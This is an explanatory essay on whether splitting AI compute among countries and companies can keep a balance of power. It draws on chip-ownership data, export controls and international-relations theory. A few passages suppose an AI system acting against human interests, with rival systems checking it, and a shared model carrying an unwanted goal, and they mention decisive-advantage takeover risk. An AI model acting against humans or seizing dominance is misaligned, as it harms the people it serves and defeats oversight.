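# Can dividing compute among countries and companies keep powerful AI systems in balance?

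## What does it mean to divide compute among jurisdictions?

Dividing compute among jurisdictions means splitting control of the world's AI processing power among several states or companies. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to build and run AI systems. The case for dividing it borrows from the balance of power, an old idea in international politics in which several powers keep one another from dominating. The hope is that no government, company or AI system could dominate if control of the hardware they all need were divided.

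A compute enclave is a stock of compute that one state or company effectively controls and its rivals cannot use. A partition is a division of the world's AI compute among several enclaves. A balance is a distribution of power in which no holder can dominate the others, alone or by surprise. It depends on what the holders can do to each other and does not require equal shares of compute. Whether a partition can create and maintain a balance is an open question.

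### Why divide the chips?

Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. During training, computers process a huge body of data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a question or task. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, while running a single copy takes far fewer. But a popular model has many users, and serving them all generally takes many times more compute than training did. A country or company with few chips may therefore have an excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it.

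A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Theft or a leak can move that file across any border. A developer can also transfer part of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation.

Chips are much harder to spread around than algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates compute as easy for outsiders to detect, easy for a holder to deny to others, easy to measure, and made by few suppliers. It rates algorithms as hard to detect and deny, data as hard to detect, and human talent as hard to measure. The reasons are mostly physical. Large clusters of chips need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Whoever possesses a chip can cut its network cable or its power, and two users cannot have the same processing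 time. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. An algorithm is easy to copy once someone has published it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to divide, so it is a sensible place to start. But Sastry and colleagues also rate trained models, which they find hard to detect and measure. Dividing the chips limits what each holder can train and how many copies it can run, though it does much less to stop one holder from obtaining another's finished model.

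Chips differ widely in speed, so counting compute requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their maximum speed on 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 performs about two quadrillion such operations a second. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips, which both affect what a cluster can do. It still allows quite precise statements. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a page on a data centre campus in the Malaysian state of Johor, puts the campus's capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, up from 282,000 in January. The estimate is based on satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, and company statements.

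The same page lists the owner of those chips as unknown.

### Where the chips stand, who owns them, who can use them

That gap matters because "jurisdiction" over compute can mean at least three things, and people often mix them up when they talk about a country's compute.

The simplest way to divide compute among jurisdictions is by location. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its own soil, and in practice it can also send in the police or turn off the electricity. Compute can also be divided by the nationality of its owner or operator, since under the nationality principle a state may give orders to its own companies wherever they work. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes both the US CLOUD Act and China's National Intelligence Law as following the provider rather than the data. The first compels American providers to disclose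 data they control regardless of where it is stored, and the second obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence work, including abroad.

Data centres are often located in one country and run by a company from another. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, the sample includes projects that were only planned, and just over half had no identifiable operator. Even so, a government that pays for a data centre at home to escape foreign control may find that a foreign company runs it. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim is different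 from control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and existing agreements between states.

Last, dividing compute can mean dividing practical control, or who can run programs on the chips and who can stop them. Location does not determine control because customers can reach many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Ownership does not determine it either, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An owner also may not fully control its machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes governments that believe they have a sovereign system while critical actions still depend on a vendor's digital keys, its proprietary management software, or facilities in a foreign region.

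Epoch AI now keeps separate counts that roughly match these meanings. It estimates national shares from customs records, tracks which companies own the chips, and, in *AI Chip Users*, estimates how much computing the leading developers use. A claim that a country or company "has" a given share of the world's compute is hard to interpret without knowing which count it comes from.

A data centre can be in one country, have an owner from a second and a main user from a third. Bridge Data Centres, a company based in Singapore, has a large site called MY06 in Johor, Malaysia. Bridge's American owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, has backed it since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Bain Capital seeks buyer for stake in Bridge Data Centres* (2026). The anchor tenant of the site's first phase was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse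 in talks for stake* (2026) reported that a Canadian pension fund was in advanced talks to buy part of Bridge. That sale would add a fifth country to the arrangement without moving any chips.

Chinese technology companies have rented computing in Southeast Asia because US export controls stop them from buying the best Nvidia chips for use at home. Renting compute over a network from another country is called remote access, and the US moved to restrict it in November 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the new rule requires suppliers to obtain a licence for any data centre above a certain size, anywhere in the world, that serves companies headquartered in China. The rule exempts social media companies' recommendation systems, so a tenant such as ByteDance might keep some of its access. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill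 amid a boom’*, reports that after the US blacklisted seven firms it suspected of diverting chips, the Malaysian government had data centre operators told not to host those firms, lease them space or provide them with services.

Being able to use compute is therefore different from being able to deny it to others. A foreign tenant in Johor can run its own work there, but the host government, the landlord and the US government may each be able to stop it. If the tenant is Chinese, its rented chips should probably count towards China's share in a quiet year, but in a crisis it could lose them within days. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) makes a similar point about air power: a country that depends on another nation's airfield may lose access to it. So by the strict definition, rented compute of this kind is not an enclave, because others may be able to cut off the tenant's access.

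### Balance between whom?

People who want to divide compute differ in what they want to balance. Some want a balance among states. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the AI world as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, with a group of middle powers hoping to depend less on both. Others worry more about companies, and want several developers strong enough that none can dictate to the rest. Segal treats the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors, and he also considers the relationship between AI firms and the state that governs them, where he sees no working balance at present. Still others want a balance among the AI systems themselves. If a highly capable system began to act against human interests, other systems of similar strength, running on hardware it could not reach, might detect or stop it.

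Balance among companies does not guarantee balance among countries, or vice versa. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Even if they were perfectly matched, so that none could dominate the other four, all five would still be under the law of one government, and their balance would not make any foreign state safer. Two states could also have equal stocks of compute while each let a single company control all the compute inside its borders.

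Dividing compute among several enclaves may produce fewer independent AI systems than there are enclaves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes, among other measures, that a leading developer's model could run on secured chips held by another state. The receiving state could use the model privately but could not alter it or pass it on. This is an appealing way to reassure a state that has fallen behind, but both states would then have the same model, including any hidden flaw or unwanted goal. Theft and distillation can have a similar effect without any agreement between the states.

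### Partition by agreement and by default

Today's division of compute, if it counts as a partition at all, is a partition by default. It resulted from purchases, export controls, subsidies and the supply of electricity. Nobody has promised to preserve it, so a government could double its stock of chips next year without breaking a commitment. An advantage of this arrangement is that it requires no trust or negotiation.

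Under a partition by agreement, the holders of compute would accept limits and some way of checking them. Petrie and colleagues mention verified ceilings on the compute used to train a model, and a rule that large new training runs need the approval of several states. Sastry and colleagues examine an international registry of AI chips as one policy option. An agreement defines what counts as a breach, so the other parties can recognize one and have grounds to respond. The hard part is first settling who gets how much, because a state that is ahead has little reason to accept a share that freezes or shrinks its lead.

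Any agreed share would also have to cover future chips, because existing chips quickly become a smaller part of the total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's installed compute grows at the same rate, a country or company that held half of it and bought no chips for a year would end the year with a fifth.

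What would make a partition stable, whether or not anyone had agreed to it? No party should gain by breaking it. Suppose a holder values the existing division at *K*, a successful attempt to dominate at *W* and a failed attempt at *F*, and gives the attempt a probability *p* of success. Breaking the division is worthwhile when

*p* > (*K* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

If *K* is 50, *W* is 100 and *F* is 0, the holder gains by trying if its chance of success is better than even. If rivals can punish failure severely, so that *F* falls to −100, it needs a chance above 75%. But if *W* rises to 1,000, a 14% chance is enough, even with the punishment in place. These numbers are only illustrative, but the stakes of advanced AI are a problem for any balance for the same reason. If control of the technology is worth vastly more than a share of it, an attempt with a low chance of success can look attractive.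 Fear also makes an attempt more attractive, because a holder that expects a rival to move first will value the existing division less, which lowers *K*.

A stable balance must also recover from small shocks, such as a fire, a power shortage, an attack on a data centre, or one side obtaining a better chip six months early. The side that falls behind must be able to catch up before the lead becomes dangerous. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI that then speeds up the next round, would make recovery harder because a small lead could help produce a larger one. A division of compute might therefore last for years because nobody had a reason to break it, and still fail after a chance shock.

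A balance could fail through collusion, when parties meant to check one another cooperate against the people who rely on the check. It could also fail through an arms race, in which each holder builds faster and less carefully because the others do. Or one holder could achieve a breakout, a rapid gain that the others cannot match or stop in time. A large enough breakout would give that holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it dominate all rivals.

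### The alternatives

A partition needs comparing with something, and it has two main competitors.

In one arrangement, a single holder dominates, most likely a state or a company working with its government. The attraction is that a secure lead would end the race, so the leader could slow down, use its lead to work on safety, and stop reckless projects elsewhere without any bargaining among rivals who distrust each other. The outcome would then depend on the leader's judgement and restraint, and on how it gained its position. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay that sets out several such scenarios, argues that gaining this position requires secrecy and speed, leaves little room for safety work, and could provoke sabotage or a pre-emptive attack if other nuclear powers found out. The essay also warns that very few people would end up with power over everyone else.

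The other is one shared international project. In the version that *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data centre complex and accept inspections that would reveal any secret effort. This ends the race without one country winning it. But it requires far more political agreement than a partition does, possibly within a few years. It also loses the independent check that separate enclaves might provide, because there would be no outside rival to catch the project's mistakes.

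In the essay's rough estimates, the leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying for dominance, and that attempt has a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The project has a one-third chance of taking a multipolar path, which has a three-in-four chance of going well. Together, these give about 17% for a successful single holder, 25% for a successful multipolar outcome and 58% for catastrophe. These are one person's guesses. The multipolar figure covers both the shared project and rivals who stay level, under mutual threat of sabotage, until they sign a treaty. The second case is the closest in the essay to a partition, but the essay doesn't estimate its probability separately.

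## How is AI compute divided today?

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 63% in early 2024, so ownership became more concentrated even as the total grew very fast. Chinese companies together owned around 5%, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, owned almost none.

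### By owner

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report to estimate how many chips of each model they sold. It then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Where the inputs are uncertain, it runs a simulation many times with different plausible values and publishes the median result with a 90% range. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to the company that designed them, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

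Under the same method, a rented chip counts as its owner's. A chip is counted when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before it is switched on. "China" means companies based there, whether or not the state owns them. The dataset covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so it misses smuggled hardware and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional shares up to 2031, takes its 5% for China from this dataset, so that figure probably understates what Chinese companies have.

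Google is the largest single owner. It also buys Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI finds that its own chips, called TPUs, put it ahead. At the end of 2025 it had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million sold. Meta had about a tenth. Nearly a quarter of the total belongs to owners other than the five companies and China, including SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the share of the main US-headquartered cloud providers at about 80%, presumably because it includes some of those smaller firms.

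Google's lead has probably grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. But Broadcom has also planned to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, so Epoch AI can no longer safely assume that every TPU belongs to Google.

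### By location

The newest figures by country come from customs records. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records are unusually useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished unit. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何's report on the same study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

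*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older estimate, used a list of large computing clusters instead. It found that the United States had 75% of the listed clusters' performance in early 2025 and China had 15%. The drop from 15% to 10% may reflect the change of method more than any real decline in China's share.

National totals also don't show the size of individual sites, which matters for training a single very large model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

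Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world total, down from 6–7% in early 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the Indiana site had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of the world total would have been twice that. Smaller sites could explain part of the difference, since Europe 2031 counts data centres from 10 megawatts upwards, and the Indiana site may also have grown in 2026. On either estimate, Europe hosts very little compute for an economy of its size.

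Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Japan, Germany and France played only marginal roles in AI clusters, although they had long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues searched public sources and found no major AI cluster operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia.

The Gulf states and India matter mostly for the data centres they have announced. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt project, about a sixth of the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that the world had at the start of 2026. Saudi Arabia has announced three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts, and India three totalling 5 gigawatts. Some of these may never open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that speed decides where companies build, because a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million across its life. The United States and the Emirates come first in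 their ranking because large projects start up fastest there. India is fifth but would be second if it could build a year faster. A war that delayed projects in the Emirates by 18 months would push the country to fourth.

### By user

The companies that train the best-known models use far less of the world's compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX 1 million and 0.62 million respectively. The ranges are wide. DeepMind could have had between 1 and 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it splits its chips between the laboratory and the rest of the company. OpenAI's figure is firmer because the company has published the electrical power of the data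 centres it uses, from which Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10–15% of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The uncertainty is mostly about the world total. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of 16 million and 14% of 12 million. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and about half of 12 million. The rest runs other companies' models, the recommendation systems behind social media feeds and advertising, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

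These numbers leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run the developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own machines. Including those machines might raise OpenAI's total by a quarter, but OpenAI does not control them.

OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which builds competing models, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google also competes with Anthropic while renting compute to it, and says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. A developer's access to compute can therefore depend on a competitor's willingness to keep renting it out.

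The two companies that rent the most AI compute have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. If both companies kept outgrowing the industry by that margin, their combined share would rise from about 20% to 80% in five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since chip production would probably limit their growth first.

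### Why the US-China ratios disagree

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 5:1 to 14:1. Writers often quote a ratio without saying what it compares. For example, *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency, states that the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity" but does not explain what that capacity includes.

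Most of the disagreement over China's share is about which compute counts as Chinese. Epoch AI's ownership data show China with around 5% of the world total. Including smuggled chips would raise that considerably. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. That is a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide, which agrees with the 10% from customs records.

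Counting rented chips raises China's share further. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The total is 1.8 million, again close to a tenth of the world total. Adding about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad brings the estimate to 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated the compute that China's AI workloads would need and also arrived at 2.8 million, but it acknowledges a lot of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

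Estimates also differ in what they count as American compute. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, counts only compute installed in the United States, leaving out what American companies own abroad, and finds that it is six to seven times all the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium Group also estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rental, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen the gap in 2027 from six times to twelve. If so, around half of the compute that Chinese firms could otherwise use that year depends on access that Washington might close.

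| US lead over China | Date | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 1 | End of 2025 | Chips owned by five US companies and by all Chinese companies, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI, Europe 2031) |
| 7 to 1 | October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022, by country of location (Epoch AI) |
| 6 or 7 to 1 | December 2026 | Compute installed in the US and compute available to Chinese firms (Rhodium Group) |
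| 6 to 1 | April 2026 | The rest of the world's compute and China's, with smuggled and rented chips on China's side (ChinaTalk) |
| 5 to 1 | Early 2025 | Performance of listed AI supercomputers, by country of location (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) |
| "Roughly seven times" | November 2026 | No definition (Freedom Frequency) |

Where a source gives only shares, the ratio in the table is one share divided by the other.

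The shares also depend on the unit used to measure compute. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because more of its chips are weak. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work, so China's share of ownership is 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts. H100-equivalents may undervalue some of China's chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed with reduced processing speed to comply with export rules. Together these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk argues that a single H20 may beat an H100 at running finished models because its memory is so fast. Huawei's chips, on the other hand, may be overvalued, since nobody outside China has established whether they perform as well as their specifications suggest.

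The ratios that include rented chips suit a quiet year, and the ratio by location suits a crisis.

### Who can withhold what

Shares of existing chips matter less if someone can cut off the supply of new ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judges that chip production became the main limit on new AI compute in 2026, since factories take years to build. During a shortage, selling a chip to one buyer means another goes without, which gives suppliers and their governments more leverage.

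The United States has the most control over chip design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American, and the US government can forbid them to sell chips to China. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei's most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes it as stacks of memory placed right beside the processor to feed it data. South Korean firms make most of it, and US export rules restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and Huawei's weaker processors would then be the bigger problem.

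Those processors are weak largely because of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and is barred from selling them to China, so Huawei still relies on an older generation of manufacturing. The machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where ASML can sell them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Hosting a headquarters or a production site does not prove that a government controls the activity.

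Everyone is vulnerable to a disruption in chip fabrication. The highest-end chips come almost entirely from Taiwan, according to a RAND report on the island's role in the industry, so a blockade or war would stop most new AI compute at once. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to supply shocks across all types of semiconductors. For AI compute alone, however, the United States probably has more to lose, because it buys most of the advanced chips that Taiwan ships.

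China can restrict supplies too. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need, and it has required export licences for gallium since 2023. It can also refuse to buy chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They would have added nearly a third to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Beijing is apparently willing to go without them to push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns American policymakers against fixating on today's sources of US leadership and overlooking how China will use its own strengths as the technology changes.

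Europe, Japan and South Korea have more influence through the chip supply chain than through the data centres they host. Japan makes much of the equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories use. But an ally that cut off Taiwan's factories to put pressure on Washington would also cut off its own supply of chips, so the threat is hard to make credible. The allies' position in the supply chain is more useful in bargaining, and *Europe 2031* suggests that Europe use it to obtain more American-designed chips.

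### Balance, contest or dominance?

American companies as a group dominate the ownership of AI compute, but no single company does. Google, the largest owner, has a quarter of the total. The United States also dominates by location, with seven times as much compute as China and a rising share of new chips.

Compute is closest to balanced when measured by how much each leading developer uses. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceX's laboratory, which had the least of the five developers, and the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. All five are American, so this balance is within one country.

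The United States and China are the two main competitors in AI, and the United States has far more compute. China has perhaps a seventh of the world's compute, counting everything its firms can access, and no third country comes close to it in developing leading models. Chinese laboratories were only six to nine months behind American ones in November 2026, by Freedom Frequency's estimate, so the gap in models is much narrower than the gap in hardware.

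The countries in the chip supply chain depend on one another, but unequally. The United States can keep the best chips from China, but it cannot make them in large quantities without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

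## When does a balance of power hold?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that a lead as large as the American lead in compute will not last, because other states will strengthen themselves or join forces until they can match the leader. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states want to survive and that no government stands above them to protect them. A state that faces a much stronger one must then build up its own power or look for allies, which Waltz called internal and external balancing. It has reason to avoid joining the stronger side, since a victorious partner could turn on it next. Waltz therefore expected balances to form even if no state wanted one.

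For compute, internal balancing would mean building chip factories and data centres. External balancing could mean pooling chips with allies or refusing to supply the leader.

Countries sometimes balance against a state other than the strongest. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as total power. This helps explain why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. It may also explain why the Netherlands keeps its best chipmaking machines from China, even though the United States has much more compute.

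John Mearsheimer is more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they are safest when they are the strongest. Great powers therefore try to gain power whenever the likely losses are acceptable. If he is right, a holder of compute that seems content with its share may just be waiting for a chance to increase it without losing too much.

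### Two powers or several?

Waltz thought that systems with two great powers last longest. Each power knows its main rival and cannot leave others to contain that rival. Each also relies mainly on its own resources, which are more dependable than allies. Both may overreact to small events, since any loss for one looks like a gain for the other. But Waltz worried more about miscalculations when several powers have to guess who will side with whom.

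Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer made the opposite case in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). Five powers have ten relationships among them, compared with one between two powers, so a state in a larger system is more likely to need today's opponent as a partner in some other dispute. A state with four rivals can also give each only a quarter of its attention on average, and Deutsch and Singer thought states rarely go to war with a rival they pay little attention to. They applied the same reasoning to arms races. If a state responds only to the weapons that seem aimed at it, a rival with several opponents provokes a weaker response from each. They doubted such a system could last forever, though, because great powers sometimes drop out and new ones may not take their place.

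This disagreement is partly about what "stability" means. Waltz mainly meant that the number of great powers stays the same, while Deutsch and Singer also required the absence of large-scale war. The Cold War system did well at avoiding war, since the two superpowers never fought each other directly, but it ended within fifty years when one of them collapsed. The Cold War is also a poor guide to other two-power systems, because both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it.

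Systems with three great powers may be the most prone to major war. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, studied three such systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. Over 174 years they had nine central wars, meaning intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could destroy one of them. That is one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in two-power systems and one every 39 years in larger ones. These rates are only suggestive, because they rest on very few cases and Motin left out several others that did not fit his definition of a great power.

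In theory, three powers could protect one another. If A attacks B, C should help B, because C would be next. Motin replies that any two powers that stop fearing each other can crush the third. In his cases, the second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars, probably because it hoped to replace the leader and knew that the weakest state was unlikely to help the leader. When one power seemed about to collapse, the other two rushed to take its territory. Similarly, if the United States, China and a group of middle powers each had a compute enclave and the middle powers' project failed, the other two could rush to take its chips, engineers and models.

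### Is parity dangerous?

Power-transition theory holds that peace is most secure when one state is clearly ahead. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in 1958 and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, a weak state has no hope of defeating a dominant one, which gets most of what it wants without fighting. The danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Organski and Kugler found that major wars between the leading contenders happened only when one was overtaking the other, and then in about half of those cases. They found no such wars between contenders that stayed level, although there were few cases.

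How the parties reach parity in compute may matter more than parity itself. A plan that gradually raised China's share to match America's would pass through the period that Organski and Kugler considered most dangerous.

Some rivals get through such a period peacefully. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a collection of cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, includes the example of Spain and Portugal. Columbus's voyages quickly made Spain a serious rival for overseas empire, and war seemed likely. But both kingdoms remembered fighting to a damaging stalemate in the 1470s, and in 1494 they agreed to divide the newly found lands along a line through the Atlantic.

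The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) argues that lopsided power has often benefited the whole world, with NATO as an example. That may be true of a large alliance whose members restrain one another, but the NATO example is weaker support for dominance by a single state, and weaker still for dominance by a company or an AI system. A world under one dominant power might also be peaceful without being balanced, and dividing compute is meant to prevent dominance as well as war.

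### Do balances usually form?

Most of the evidence for Waltz's theory comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory on eight older or non-European systems, including ancient Assyria, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. It examines whether two or more great powers usually kept one another from dominating. It also examines how states behaved, because they might try to balance and still fail.

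In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate most of the others, an outcome known as hegemony. This finding is a serious problem for Waltz, who believed that his theory applied to all periods. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of the same project in an article.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons balancing fails. Stopping a rising power benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. States are often unsure which rival is the real danger, and may help a new conqueror by weakening an old one. An ambitious state can also buy off its opponents one at a time. Threatened states could copy the leader's methods, but powerful groups at home often resist the reforms this requires.

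Conquest also becomes harder to stop when each gain provides resources for the next. Compute probably works this way to some extent, since a company can use the income from its chips to buy more. Recursive self-improvement would make this effect much stronger. In Europe, new powers from the edges of the system, such as Russia and the United States, helped restore the balance. No outside region is left to supply a new great power today, though a country with little compute now could still build more.

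*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review in Duck of Minerva of four books in this debate, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. A weaker version might, in which the pressures Waltz described are real but do not reliably produce a balance. This seems right, and it means that we cannot count on a partition of compute to restore itself once it is upset. Still, some of the ancient systems remained divided for generations before one state took over, and a partition that lasted even twenty years might be enough to get through the riskiest period of AI development.

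### Which shares protect their holders?

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose worked out mathematically in 1989 which divisions of power allow every state to survive. They distinguished system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which shares change only because some economies grow faster than others. In the simplest version of their model, a coalition wins if it has more than half of the total power. A state survives if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, because other states may need it and so have a reason to preserve it.

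Suppose three enclaves have 40, 35 and 25 units of compute. Any two together can beat the third, so each enclave can turn a losing side into a winning one. For example, the enclave with 25 units could join the one with 35, and their combined 60 would defeat the one with 40.

The two larger holders might still consider destroying the smallest and dividing its 25 units. But only two holders would then remain, and whichever had more than 50 units could destroy the other. Each would therefore accept only an exact 50–50 split, which would give the holder of 40 another 10 units. The smallest holder can offer it those 10 units immediately, which would make the shares 50, 35 and 15. The largest could not win alone, and the other two together could not beat it. Neither of the larger holders would want to help the other grow any further. The smallest holder survives but loses two-fifths of its compute,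 so this is system stability without resource stability.

With shares of 75, 15 and 10, the two smaller holders together have only 25 units, so they cannot form a winning coalition. The largest does not need either of them. Today's division of compute by location looks much more like this example than the previous one.

A more equal division of compute does not always protect the weakest holder. If four holders have shares of 45, 30, 20 and 5, the middle two together have exactly half and need the smallest holder's 5 units for a majority. If 5 units moved from the largest holder to the one with 20, the shares would be 40, 30, 25 and 5. The middle two would then have a majority with 55 units, and no group would need the smallest holder to reach one.

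The model assumes that allies can combine their power and trust each other to use it. But compute is hard to combine. Two countries with different chips in distant data centres may not be able to use them together to train one large model, so a coalition with 60 units of compute could be weaker than a single holder with 50.

When one holder has 75 units, the others need another kind of power, most obviously nuclear weapons. Suppose the leader could seize its nearest rival's 15 units and end up with 90, but nuclear retaliation would leave it with nothing. The leader would gain on average if the chance of retaliation were below one in six, because five-sixths of 90 is 75. To deter it, the rival would need weapons that could survive whatever the leader's AI could do to find or disable them, and a believable threat to use them.

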